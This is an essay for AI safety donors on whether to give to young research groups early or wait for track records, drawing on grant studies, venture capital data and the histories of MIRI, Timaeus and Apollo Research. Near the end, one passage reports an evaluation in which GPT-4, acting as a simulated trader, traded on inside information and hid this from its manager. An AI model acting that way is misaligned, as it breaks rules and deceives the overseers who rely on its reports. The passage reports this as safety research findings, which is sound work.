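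*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and traced much of the disagreement to differences in tasks and comparisons. For instance, some favorable results on classifying text came from comparisons with a weak alternative, and the advantage shrank when researchers added a stronger one.

A donor who waited from 2023 to 2025 would have learned a good deal, but that information came from a team that ran a direct comparison with an inexpensive alternative on about 9,000 examples. Donors who want to know whether an agenda works could fund that kind of test early instead of waiting for someone else to run it.

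### MIRI's change of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, spent years on the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. In 2017, alongside that work, it began new research that it described as relying much more on hands-on programming. It aimed to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without building on the training methods behind today's systems. MIRI described the program publicly in 2018 but kept much of the research private.

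*2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, as writing that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure whether the way they had carried it out was to blame. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling back and looking for new approaches.

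Some of the mathematical work continued, and MIRI named two theoretical projects, Cartesian Frames and Infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public research of that year. By 2024, MIRI had shifted its focus to communications and policy and was doing much less alignment research. The older ideas still attract a little funding elsewhere. One of the 18 proposals in the FutureSearch forecasts was for mathematical work on how an AI system could trust its successors, a problem MIRI had long studied. FutureSearch forecast a 22 percent chance that two other safety groups would adopt the work, or 33 percent if it received the full $144,000.

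| After | Sparse autoencoders, from 2023 | MIRI's new program, from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | The method worked on larger models, and leading laboratories were investing in it | MIRI was hiring and had changed its methods, with few results to judge |
| 2 years | Simpler methods had won several practical tests, and DeepMind had cut back | MIRI had explained its aims in public, but much of the work was private |
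| 4 years | Not until 2027; after three years, a tool in regular use whose value researchers dispute | MIRI had judged the program a failure |

After one year, a donor would probably have been too optimistic about sparse autoencoders and would have known very little about MIRI's program. The donor could have learned much more about sparse autoencoders in the second year because outsiders could test that research. To judge MIRI's program, the donor would have needed private information or had to wait nearly four years. By then, the answer was little help in deciding whether to give to MIRI, which had enough money and held no fundraiser that winter.

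Suppose the donor in the worked example could learn for certain whether the young group is strong, but only after four years. This would raise the expected good from 4 units to 5.8, so waiting would be better only if the gift kept at least 69 percent of its value. Under the earlier assumptions about timelines and returns, that requires transformative AI to be more than about nine years away, compared with just over seven for the one-year record. The group also has only eight months of runway, so it would need other funding to last four years.

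### Why records mislead

Some results are never public. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 52 grantees who had asked for no public report of their grants. Those grantees received $1.41 million, about 12 percent of the money paid out. In the next report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues listed 13 grantees without public reports and another 25 who wanted anonymity, out of 141 grants. Sempere, who reviewed grants from the fund, shared his judgements of each grant with some of its managers but didn't publish them, because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and he might be wrong. A small donor who waits for a public record may therefore be waiting for information that large funders already have and nobody intends to publish.

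A different problem with policy work is that the people it influences seldom say so. According to the FutureSearch rationales, Forethought's research already circulates widely among policy researchers, and its staff advise people at leading AI companies. The forecast nevertheless gave only a 12 percent chance that two official documents would cite its new work as a basis for action by the end of 2028. AI companies also privately use tools from the safety group Transluce but rarely name them in published evaluations. A donor who insists on documented influence will undervalue groups like these.

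A grant can also look more successful than it is. Astral Codex Ten was most impressed by its lobbying and advocacy grantees, one of which helped get the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. But it raised the possibility that lobbyists are just better than scientists at sounding successful, and that politicians encourage everyone who visits them. It also reported that other grantmakers feared one lobbying group that looked excellent was doing net harm by taking attention from groups that might have been more effective.

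Verdicts can also change quickly. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports results on sparse autoencoders that were "substantially more negative" than those the same team had posted a few months earlier. A donor persuaded by the first post would have regretted giving by the second. Yet Anthropic was using the method in 2026, which might have surprised anyone who dismissed it in 2025. Grants within a disappointing agenda can still be worthwhile. Two of Manifund's 2023 successes, totaling $27,500, funded work on open tools for this kind of research, and DeepMind and Anthropic have since used the infrastructure that one of the projects built.

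Long delays make it harder to judge grants by their results. Looking back on ten years of Open Philanthropy, Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that its early grants had only just become old enough to show material signs of impact. An evaluation after one or two years mostly shows whether a group produced something, because effects on the world usually take longer.

Grantees also know that funders are watching, and may choose work that shows up well. This doesn't require bad faith, since researchers naturally work on what they can measure. In sparse autoencoder research, progress was easy to measure by how accurately the features could reconstruct a model's activity. These scores kept improving, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that better scores may not make the method more useful for practical tasks. Smith and colleagues likewise urged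 researchers to spend much less effort on raising such scores and more on the method's basic limits.

A replication project funded by Astral Codex Ten checked eleven important psychology papers, and nine of them held up. The project concluded that a more common problem now is "importance hacking", in which researchers write up a result of little value so that reviewers think it is important. A donor who judges an AI safety group by counting its papers could make the same mistake as those reviewers. Waiting for papers also gives young groups more reason to write ones that impress donors.

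## Whether past success predicts later success in science and venture capital

A few dozen AI safety grants are too few to show how well one year's results predict the next year's. Researchers can check the outcomes of many thousands of grants by science agencies and investments in young companies by venture capital firms. These outcomes are citations, jobs and stock market listings, which AI safety donors don't value for their own sake, but the outcomes can still show how strongly past success tends to predict later success. The worked example assumed a fairly strong link, with success rates of 0.7 for good groups and 0.3 for weak ones.

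### Judging proposals before there are results

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, panels of scientists score each grant application. The agency ranks the scores from 0 (best) to 100 and mostly funds from the top until the money runs out. Among more than 130,000 standard research grants funded between 1980 and 2008, those that scored about ten points worse had 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications. This comparison adjusts for the applicant's earlier papers, grants and institution, so the panels apparently saw something in the proposals that wasn't on the applicant's CV.

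*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH's funding cutoff seldom falls outside that range. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17 percent produced no citations.

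The two results are compatible. Grants with better scores get more citations on average, but citations vary enormously among grants with the same score. A small average difference helps an agency that makes thousands of grants, but hardly helps a donor choosing between two groups.

Fang and colleagues also calculated the chance that a grant from the more-cited half had a better panel score than one from the less-cited half. The result was 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The record in the worked example gives 0.70 on the same measure. A yes-or-no record would be as weak as the panel scores if good groups succeeded with probability 0.54 and weak groups with probability 0.46. A success would raise the chance that the young group is good from 0.3 to 0.33, well below the 0.4 the donor needs. The 0.54 is rough because Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust citations for the year of the award.

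Reviewers are better at spotting seriously flawed proposals than at ranking good ones, so the evidence applies best to a donor choosing among groups that other funders already take seriously.

Success was also hard to predict from business plans in a Nigerian competition. McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, followed more than 2,100 entrants for three years. About half had won grants averaging almost $50,000. Judges with local business experience had spent 30 to 45 minutes on each anonymized plan, but their scores didn't predict survival, sales or profits. Among winners, those with higher scores had more employees, but this link weakened and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for grant size.

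Economists' models, built from a few facts such as the owner's age, sex and score on a reasoning test, did somewhat better than the judges. For entrants who hadn't won, predicting that every business would still be running was right 59 percent of the time, and the judges' scores were no more accurate. The best of the economists' models was right 67 percent of the time, as was the reasoning test alone. Machine learning with 566 possible predictors reached 66 percent at most.

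For AI safety, where a few grants may account for most of the value, it matters more whether anyone can identify the very best. The best models typically found about 20 percent of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10 percent by chance. That accuracy is poor but could still be useful. Among the non-winners, the tenth of firms ranked highest by the reasoning test or one of the better models had three to four times the profits of a random selection. The margins of error were wide, and among the competition's winners, the judges' top picks earned less than a random selection would have.

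McKenzie and Sansone also compare their results with an earlier competition in Ghana. Similar models explained 23 percent of the variation in sales there, and 10 to 13 percent among non-winners in Nigeria. The Ghanaian firms had been in business for nine years on average, and the researchers could use their past sales and profits as predictors. These track records probably improved the predictions, but most AI safety groups have existed for far less than nine years.

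### What a venture firm's first ten investments predict

When donors can't predict well which organizations will succeed, they can learn a lot by waiting for results, but only if those results reflect lasting qualities of the organizations. Venture capital is a good test case because its successful firms tend to stay successful, which is much rarer among mutual funds and hedge funds.

In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) studied 46,013 American venture capital investments made between 1961 and 2008 (the count is from IESE Business School, 2019). They counted an investment as a success if the company later held an initial public offering (IPO), which about 20 percent did. They then examined how well the share of IPOs among a venture capital firm's first ten investments predicted the share among its later ones.

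Each additional early IPO predicted a later IPO rate about 1.6 percentage points higher, an increase equal to 8 percent of the average rate. A firm with four early IPOs instead of two would have a later rate of about 23 percent instead of 20, so only about a sixth of its early lead would last. Nanda and colleagues kept the 8 percent figure when they published the study in a journal in 2020.

A success predicts later success much more strongly in the worked example than in venture capital. In the example, a group that succeeds this year has a 0.50 chance of succeeding again next year, compared with 0.36 for a group that doesn't. For two venture firms' predicted chances of success to differ that much, one would need almost nine more IPOs than the other among its first ten investments. The comparison is a bit unfair because an IPO depends mostly on the company, which the venture firm only chooses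 and advises. The two researchers do their own work, so their results should reflect their ability more closely. A fund or regrantor is a better match for the venture firm, and ten grants are probably too few to tell whether it is skilled or lucky.

Much of the early success looked like luck. When Nanda and colleagues compared only investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage of company growth, about half of the persistence disappeared. They also looked at how other firms' investments had done in the segments where a firm made its first ten investments. Those outcomes predicted the firm's later success about as well as its own early results did. When firms moved into new segments, those with early successes chose no better than the rest, which suggests that their success didn't come from foreseeing which segments would boom.

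Early success did bring better opportunities. Founders often choose a well-known investor even when its terms are worse, and other venture firms want to invest with it. After early successes, firms joined larger groups of investors and put a smaller share of their money into companies' first funding rounds, where it is hardest to tell which companies will do well. Changes like these accounted for 57 to 74 percent of the persistence that remained within segments. The advantage had mostly disappeared by a firm's sixtieth investment, which typically came in its third or fourth fund.

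The study measured how often companies went public rather than investors' returns, so it could have missed firms that are good at dropping failures early. It also cites earlier research in which most of the persistence belonged to individual partners rather than their firms. That is a reason to look at what a new group's founders did elsewhere, even if the group has no results yet.

In AI safety, the closest thing to a market segment is a research agenda. A group that succeeded with sparse autoencoders in 2024, when leading laboratories were investing in the method, may owe its success to the topic and the timing. A donor can check by comparing the group with others that worked on the same agenda in the same year. If most of them also succeeded, the group's record is better evidence about the agenda than about the group.

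An investor may not care whether a venture firm's early success was luck, because the success gives the firm better access to companies and so raises its returns either way. This is partly true for donors too, since early success may bring a safety group better applicants and collaborators. But a donor also needs to know how much the gift would add, and an equally capable group that had no lucky start might gain more from it.

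### How winning money builds a record

The Dutch national research council ranks researchers who apply for a €250,000 grant soon after finishing a PhD, and funds those above a cutoff. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. Reviewers had scored the two groups almost identically, so which side an applicant landed on was close to chance.

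Of the applicants who scored just above the cutoff for an early-career grant, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of those just below. Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. Publications and citations showed no jump at the cutoff, so the early grant made its winners better at getting money without measurably improving their research.

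Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, in which success brings more success whatever the underlying merit. Part of the reason was that 59 percent of the narrow winners applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 40 percent of the narrow losers. But the winners who applied also succeeded more often, at about 44 percent compared with 25 percent for the losers. Reviewers may have given credit for the earlier grant, or the winners may have had more time to write a good proposal.

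In the worked example, a success multiplies the odds that a group is good by 2.3. Among applicants near the Dutch cutoff, knowing that someone won a mid-career grant multiplies the odds that they had won the early grant by 2.6. A donor who took the later grant as a sign of quality would mostly have been identifying people who were lucky the first time.

More recent evidence suggests that the effect is real but usually much smaller. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26 percent of early winners and 15 percent of early losers won funding later. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, so most of the overall difference came from differences between the applicants. Few of these programs had a sharp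 cutoff, so the comparison is less clean than the Dutch one. The study also followed applicants only within a single funder, so it missed money they won elsewhere.

Traag and colleagues found that the effect arose mainly because winners applied again more often. Earlier winners didn't get better review scores, and may have got slightly worse ones. That is reassuring about reviewers, but it doesn't help a donor who sees only finished records, because people who stop applying get no later grants.

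The replication also tested an earlier finding that narrow losers who reapply go on to do work that is cited more often than narrow winners' work. The most likely explanation is that only the stronger losers reapply. According to a public review of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, the pattern seems to come from just one of the six funders. A safety group still operating after several rejections may similarly be better than average because weaker groups have quit, though this is weak evidence.

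Early funding sometimes improves the work. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) found that British winners of early medical grants later brought in more research income but had no other advantage in academic output overall. Women who won did gain more citations and influence than women who didn't. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review of ways to fund science, notes that some repeat wins are to be expected simply because the winners are good researchers.

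These findings matter for the worked example because its success rates ignore how much money a group had. Suppose well-funded groups have a visible success with probability 0.8 if they are good and 0.6 if they are weak, while for poorly funded groups the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose also that 30 percent of groups are good, and that half of both good and weak groups are well funded. A donor who ignores funding would conclude that any group with a success has a 0.41 chance of being good, and would give to it. The chance is actually 0.52 if the group is poorly funded and 0.36 if it is well funded, and in the well-funded case the donor should have chosen the older organization.

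A donor comparing two groups' track records should ask what each group spent to produce its results. This matters especially in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving's early funding choices largely determine which groups have any results a year later.

### How informative a record has to be

If waiting does no harm and the young group is certain to survive, its record doesn't have to predict its quality very well to be useful. If weak groups fail as often as good groups succeed, as with success rates of 0.3 and 0.7, and the group has a 0.3 starting chance of being good, the record has some value once good groups succeed with probability above 0.61. Delay raises that threshold. The table uses the earlier assumptions about timelines and investment returns.

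| Years left | Success rate good groups need, if the young group is certain to survive | If it has a 50% chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.98 | No record is good enough |

A record of 0.7 and 0.3 justifies waiting only in the top row, and only if the group is sure to survive. The 0.54 from the NIH panels is too low to justify waiting in any row.

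A weak record is most useful to an undecided donor. At a starting chance of 0.4, the two groups look equally good, and a record of 0.54 and 0.46 is worth 0.19 units. Waiting for that record makes sense if the group will survive and the delay reduces the gift's value by less than about 5 percent.

Several weak results together can also be as informative as one strong result. If good groups succeed 60 percent of the time and weak ones 40 percent, a donor who judges a group by the majority of seven independent results does about as well as one who sees a single result when the rates are 70 and 30 percent. If the rates are 54 and 46 percent, matching that accuracy takes more than forty results, which no two-person group will produce in a year. The results also have to be independent, and they won't be if one early grant paid for all of them.

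## Experiments on what early funding does for survival

A gift to the young group matters most if the group would otherwise close. Comparing funded groups with unfunded ones is a poor way to estimate how often that happens, because funders tend to pick stronger groups. Suppose that 30 percent of groups are good, and that good groups survive the year with probability 0.75 and weak ones with probability 0.4, whether or not anyone funds them. If a funder backs 60 percent of the good groups and 20 percent of the weak ones, about 60 percent of the funded groups will survive, compared with 46 percent of the others, even though funding had no effect on survival.

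A lottery avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the money. Without a lottery, economists often compare applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off, as in the Dutch study of early-career grants. This method, called regression discontinuity, reveals little about applicants far from the cut-off. That matters less to a donor who is undecided about a group, since such a group is probably near the cut-off too.

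### A lottery for $50,000 grants in Nigeria

The largest lottery took place in YouWiN!, the Nigerian business competition whose judges had failed to predict which firms would survive. Nearly 24,000 people applied in the first year (McKenzie 2017, *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*). The highest-scoring plans won automatically, and McKenzie drew another 729 winners at random from 1,841 semifinalists, some of whom wanted to start a business and some of whom already had one.

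Winners received about $50,000 on average, in four payments. The last two depended on meeting modest targets for sales and hiring, and 97 percent of winners received all four. In the table, the figures with a grant are the average for those who lost the lottery plus McKenzie's estimate of the grant's effect.

| | New ventures, no grant | New ventures, with grant | Existing firms, no grant | Existing firms, with grant |
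|---|---|---|---|---|
| In business after 1 year | 55% | 77% | 87% | 95% |
| In business after 3 years | 54% | 91% | 76% | 95% |
| In business after 5 years | 53% | 77% | 76% | 86% |
| Ten or more workers after 3 years | 11% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| Average workers after 3 years | 3.8 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 10.0 |

The grants raised survival rates, but most applicants who lost the lottery were still in business three years later. Among existing firms, it took about five grants, or $250,000, to have one more firm open after three years. Among new ventures, it took fewer than three grants. Winners also employed far more people, so the grants helped even firms that would have survived without them.

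The three-year survey took place at least a year after the last payment, so the grants weren't just covering the winners' current bills. After five years the effects were smaller but still substantial. Nigeria was in a severe economic crisis by then, which may have held back the winners' growth.

McKenzie found that winners had bought more equipment and stock and hired more people, but had no more confidence, mentors or business contacts than the losers. The grants also barely changed how much money firms raised from banks or investors. Very few firms in either group had such funding, so the grants mostly provided money that firms would not have got elsewhere.

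A larger share of winners than of losers answered the surveys, which could bias the results. But the grant would have had a positive effect on survival even if every missing winner had closed and every missing loser was still in business. The effect on profits is less certain because profits varied so much between firms.

### A small first grant and a large second one

American energy startups have more investors to turn to. In 2013, the US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research program offered small firms up to $150,000 for about nine months of early testing. Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, paid over two years. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compared firms just above and just below the cut-off for the smaller grant. Officials ranked the firms in each competition, typically about eleven, without knowing how many would win. A separate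 office then decided how many to fund, usually one or two, so the officials couldn't easily place a favorite just above the cut-off.

An earlier draft, Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that the small grant nearly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent, and that more than half of this effect appeared within a year. Howell (2019), *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* and fossil energy grants, found that the small grant also raised a firm's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250 percent.

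In the online appendix to *Financing Innovation*, winners were an estimated 11 to 15 percentage points more likely than losers to still be in business. The 2014 draft found no robust effect on survival, so this result is less certain than the one for venture capital.

The large grant did much less. It doubled citation-weighted patents but cost more than six times as much as the small grant, and Howell found no significant effect on employment, wages or revenue. It also did not measurably help firms raise venture capital. Too few firms applied for each large grant to compare those near the cutoff, so she compared all winners with all losers. That method probably overstates the grant's effect, since the winners were likely stronger firms to begin with.

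The applicants for the large grant were also an unusual group. In Howell's draft, 37 percent of small-grant winners never applied for the large one, and 19 percent of these non-applicants raised venture capital within two years of their first award. Only 8 or 9 percent of applicants did, whether or not they won the large grant. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her own research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes this to the program's rules, which barred a firm from applying if investors owned more than half of it or if it had changed its business strategy.

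So the results don't show that later money is useless to a strong organization, but they point to a problem for donors who plan a second gift. The groups that did best with the first gift may have found other funders and stopped asking, so those still asking may be weaker than average.

The small grant worked best for firms with the fewest alternatives. In the draft, it raised the chance of venture capital by 13.6 percentage points for firms under ten years old and by 4.7 points for older ones. *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes* (Brown and Howell, 2018) reports that some effects appeared only among first-time winners. The $112 million the department spent on 111 large grants in 2012 could have funded small grants for about 750 more firms.

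### A certificate or a prototype

Investors might have treated the small grant as a sign of quality. The cash might also have made a firm a better investment regardless of how the firm spent it, or it might have paid for a prototype that resolved investors' doubts. The difference matters to donors because, if the grant helped by signaling quality, a respected donor could help a group with a token gift and a public endorsement.

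Howell tested the certificate explanation using the officials' rankings, which investors never saw. If officials could recognize good firms, higher-ranked winners should have done better than lower-ranked winners, and likewise among losers. Howell found no such pattern, so a rational investor would have learned nothing from an award. The large grant had less effect per dollar than the small one, which would not have happened if cash alone explained the effect.

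The remaining explanation is that the grants helped by paying for prototypes. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a small grant in May 2011 to test its equipment and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said that the testing had helped and that the award itself had not served as certification. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists Howell interviewed also thought the grants didn't serve as certification.

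This is an argument by elimination, and Howell acknowledges that she can't rule out certification. Investors might have trusted the officials' judgement even though it wasn't informative. The size of the grant provides some further evidence that the money itself mattered. In 2008 and 2009, when the small grant was $100,000, it raised the chance of venture capital by about 9 percentage points, according to Howell's appendix. In 2010 and 2011, when it was $150,000, the effect was 18 points. If certification were the cause, the effect should have been about the same for both amounts, though economic conditions also changed between the two periods.

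Santoleri et al. had a more direct test, because the European grant scheme they studied gave some firms a stamp of quality but no money. Those firms did not improve, while firms that received grants did.

How much freedom a grant gives its winner may also matter. The US Air Force ran competitions on narrowly specified topics alongside open ones, in which firms could propose anything useful. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to raise venture capital and to have the military adopt its technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on either (NBER). Open competitions attracted newer firms, but openness also seemed to help firms that entered both kinds.

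### Startups that angel investors nearly funded

Angel investors are individuals who put their own money into young companies, often in groups that hear pitches together. Kerr, Lerner and Schoar (2014), in *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance*, studied companies that had pitched to two successful groups. The companies the angels funded did better in survival, growth and later fundraising than the ones they rejected. In the working paper, Kerr and colleagues put the typical improvement at 30 to 50 percent.

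They then compared companies just above and just below the level of interest within an angel group at which the chance of funding rose sharply. Those just above it still survived and grew better, but were no more likely to raise further money. So the angels probably chose companies that could raise money anyway, which made angel money appear to attract other investors in the simple comparison.

The survival effect may not come entirely from the money, since angels also give advice and make introductions. *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* suggests that financing may not be the most important thing angel groups provide. A donor with $100,000 and no experience running a research group might therefore have less effect than these angels did.

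Extra early money can also go to the wrong companies. US state tax credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18 percent, but the additional money mostly went to slow-growing firms or replaced investment that would have happened anyway. Howell's NBER summary reports no apparent effect on jobs or the number of new high-tech firms.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Scientists who lose a grant competition can often continue their research, because many have university jobs. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed 1,184 scientists who had recently begun applying for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health. Of these, 561 had scored just well enough to win, and 623 had just missed. The grant averaged $1.3 million over five years.

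Narrowly missing funding made a scientist about 13 percentage points more likely to disappear permanently from the agency's records within ten years. That is a serious loss, but it also means the decision probably made no difference to whether most of these scientists stayed. Some who left may have continued doing research elsewhere.

Over the next five years, 16.1 percent of the papers by near-miss scientists who stayed were among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for narrow winners who stayed. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person. The near-miss group received about $270,000 less per person from the agency in those five years, but the funding gap closed in the following five years.

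The near-miss group still did better after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the obvious explanation, that rejection had driven out the weaker scientists. They removed narrow winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same share of their members. To make the remaining winners look as good as possible, they removed those who had turned out worst, with the most papers and the fewest hits.

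Suppose 100 narrow winners wrote ten papers each, and 133 of the 1,000 papers were hits. Removing twelve people who never wrote a hit would raise the hit rate from 13.3 to 15.1 percent, still below the near misses' 16.1 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that the scientists who stayed in each group had similar records before the funding decision. They concluded that the setback itself had probably improved some scientists' work, but changes in collaborators, topics and institutions didn't explain how.

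The finding may not hold elsewhere, since the pattern in the six-funder replication seems to have come from only one funder. Still, the study is evidence that not everyone who goes unfunded disappears. Wang and colleagues also warn against deliberately making life harder for young scientists, since a setback can help only those who survive it.

### Announcing the first gift

A first gift might also help a group survive by persuading others to give. In the field experiment that supported Andreoni's theory of seed money, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) sent letters to 3,000 households asking for donations to a university campaign. Households told that the campaign already had 67 percent of the money it needed gave nearly six times as much as those told it had 10 percent. But the experiment measured donations to a single campaign at an established university, so it couldn't show whether seed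 money keeps a new organization open.

### What carries over to AI safety groups

None of these experiments tested whether early money kept young nonprofits open. The companies could sell something, and many of the scientists had employers, but an AI safety group may have no income except donations. A gift probably affects its survival over the next year more than the Nigerian grants affected the survival of existing firms. Of the existing firms that received no grant, 87 percent survived the first year.

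The effect may also end sooner for the young group than for the Nigerian winners, who used the money to buy equipment and build businesses that could then support themselves. The largest Nigerian grants equaled more than six years of sales for the median existing firm. A $100,000 gift to the young group pays for four months, and then it has to look for donors again.

The Nigerian results also suggest that a small pilot is unlikely to improve survival enough to be better than waiting. In the worked example, if a group has a 55 percent chance of surviving the year unfunded, a pilot costing a tenth of the budget has to raise that chance to about 88 percent to be better than waiting. The Nigerian grants raised the share of new ventures in business from 55 to 77 percent after one year, when the median winner had received about $25,000. The share among winners reached 91 percent after three years,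 but by then they had received all their money.

Since the group can't sell anything, its survival beyond those four months depends on finding the next funder. The American energy grants helped firms raise more money, but the Nigerian grants and the angel investments mostly didn't. The energy grants paid for tests that investors could use to judge a technology. A donor could try to do the same by funding a specific experiment that would settle another funder's doubts, instead of four more months of general work.

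Even then, most such gifts wouldn't lead to further funding. Every hundred of the small energy grants produced about nine additional venture-backed firms, in a market with many investors. An AI safety group has far fewer funders to approach, and one of them provides over half the money. Before paying for the experiment, the donor could ask that funder whether any result would change its decision.

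Howell also found that the small grant had more effect when venture capital was scarce, although she warns that other economic conditions might explain the pattern. If the same is true in AI safety, a gift to the young group will do more before the Anthropic employees can sell their shares than after, provided they give some of the proceeds to groups like it.

The worked example also treated closure as the end of the group's work, which may be too pessimistic. Researchers whose group closes can join another one or start again, much as many of the rejected scientists carried on. Suppose the young group has a 50 percent chance of surviving unfunded and, if it closes, its researchers have an even chance of continuing the same work somewhere the donor can fund. The donor then has a 75 percent chance of still being able to support the work next year. That is high enough to make waiting better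 than a pilot if delay does no harm, so asking the two researchers what they would do if the money ran out would help the donor decide.

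## AI safety organizations that got early money and ones that ran out

AI safety has too few groups for a lottery like the Nigerian one, so donors know about early money in the field mostly from the histories of individual groups. Timaeus began much as the two researchers in the example did. In the summer of 2023, its founders asked for money to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, a research agenda that assumes much of an AI model's inner structure forms in distinct stages during training. Researchers who could detect those stages might be able to tell when a model acquires a dangerous ability.

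The founders said in their Manifund proposal that they had no other funding. They had already run a conference on the underlying mathematics for about 140 people online and 40 in person, and one of them, Daniel Murfet, was a professor with dozens of published papers. But nobody knew how common the stages were, and the founders planned to use the six months to find out.

Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in August 2023. When Timaeus announced itself that October, it said it could use another $500,000 and hoped to raise $1 million to $5 million the next spring if the research went well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 later that autumn. In February 2024, six months after the first grant, Timaeus (2024) reported finding previously hidden stages in the training of a small language model. By then it had six people and enough money to last until October. Two of the papers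 in that report were mostly or entirely finished before the launch, so they are better evidence about the founders than about the grant.

Large funders arrived a year later. Good Ventures' grant record *Timaeus* lists $1,557,000 for January 2025, and Manifund mentions another $2 million from Coefficient Giving that year. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which has four founders from Timaeus and three from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving followed in July with a grant to Resolution of up to $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

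Manifund has calculated what its regrants would be worth if donors could own shares in a charity's success. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 the group raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. By that measure, the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's whole regranting budget so far.

The 20 percent is a guess, and the calculation counts money from a later funder as good already done. Resolution has had its grant for only five months. The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the regrants. Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, told Manifund that the money "meant that we could start months earlier than we otherwise would have." The founders had already sent a similar application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funded them a few months later.

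Suppose the regrants brought all of Timaeus's work forward by three months. If seven years were left, those months would be worth 3.6 percent of the total under the earlier assumption about timelines, or $1.1 million on Manifund's measure. That is still an excellent return, at eight times the gift. The true figure could be higher if the regrants helped persuade the later funders, or if the founders would have taken other jobs while they waited.

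Between Timaeus' first results in February 2024 and the Good Ventures money in January 2025, a donor could have read the group's papers and then given it $100,000 that it needed. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked Manifund's users in 2024 for $670,000 to extend its runway from six months to about a year. It received $80,680.

That second grant was also hard to judge by its results. It was meant to support four projects, but Timaeus reported in its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* that it never carried out two of them: a detector for hidden behaviors in models and a study of one way to defeat their safeguards. Timaeus attributed this to the funding shortfall and to changes in priorities during the research. The other two projects contributed to later papers. A donor who checked the grant against its proposal would have marked it down, even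 though the organization was doing well enough to raise millions.

### Apollo Research and two smaller grants

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning they pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. It launched in May 2023 with eight people and about $2 million from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In September its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, described it as an organization "without a long track record" in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). Two months later Apollo showed that GPT-4, playing a stock trader in a simulation, would trade on inside information and then hide this from its manager.

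By 2026 Apollo had about forty people and had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. Manifund (2026) estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors that year, which would give a roughly tenfold return on the $335,000 that Manifund's regrantors contributed between August and December 2023. Manifund is less excited about this grant than about some others because Apollo had already raised $2 million. Apollo would very probably have survived its first year without the regrants, so a donor who wanted to keep a group from closing would have had little effect here.

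Much smaller gifts may have mattered more. In October 2023 the philosopher Robert Long had ideas for experiments on AI consciousness but wasn't sure whether to ask for the desk and access to AI models he needed to run them. A regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of his time so he could do research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluation that an AI company commissioned for one of its leading models. ChinaTalk was running part-time on $35,000 a year when regrantors gave it $38,000. The money let its founder do less paid consulting, and ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff.

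Each gift freed one capable person from other work, which is a cheap way to produce a track record. But both examples come from Manifund's fundraising appeal, and Manifund would not have included a grantee who took $7,200, spent five weeks on an idea and went back to applying for jobs.

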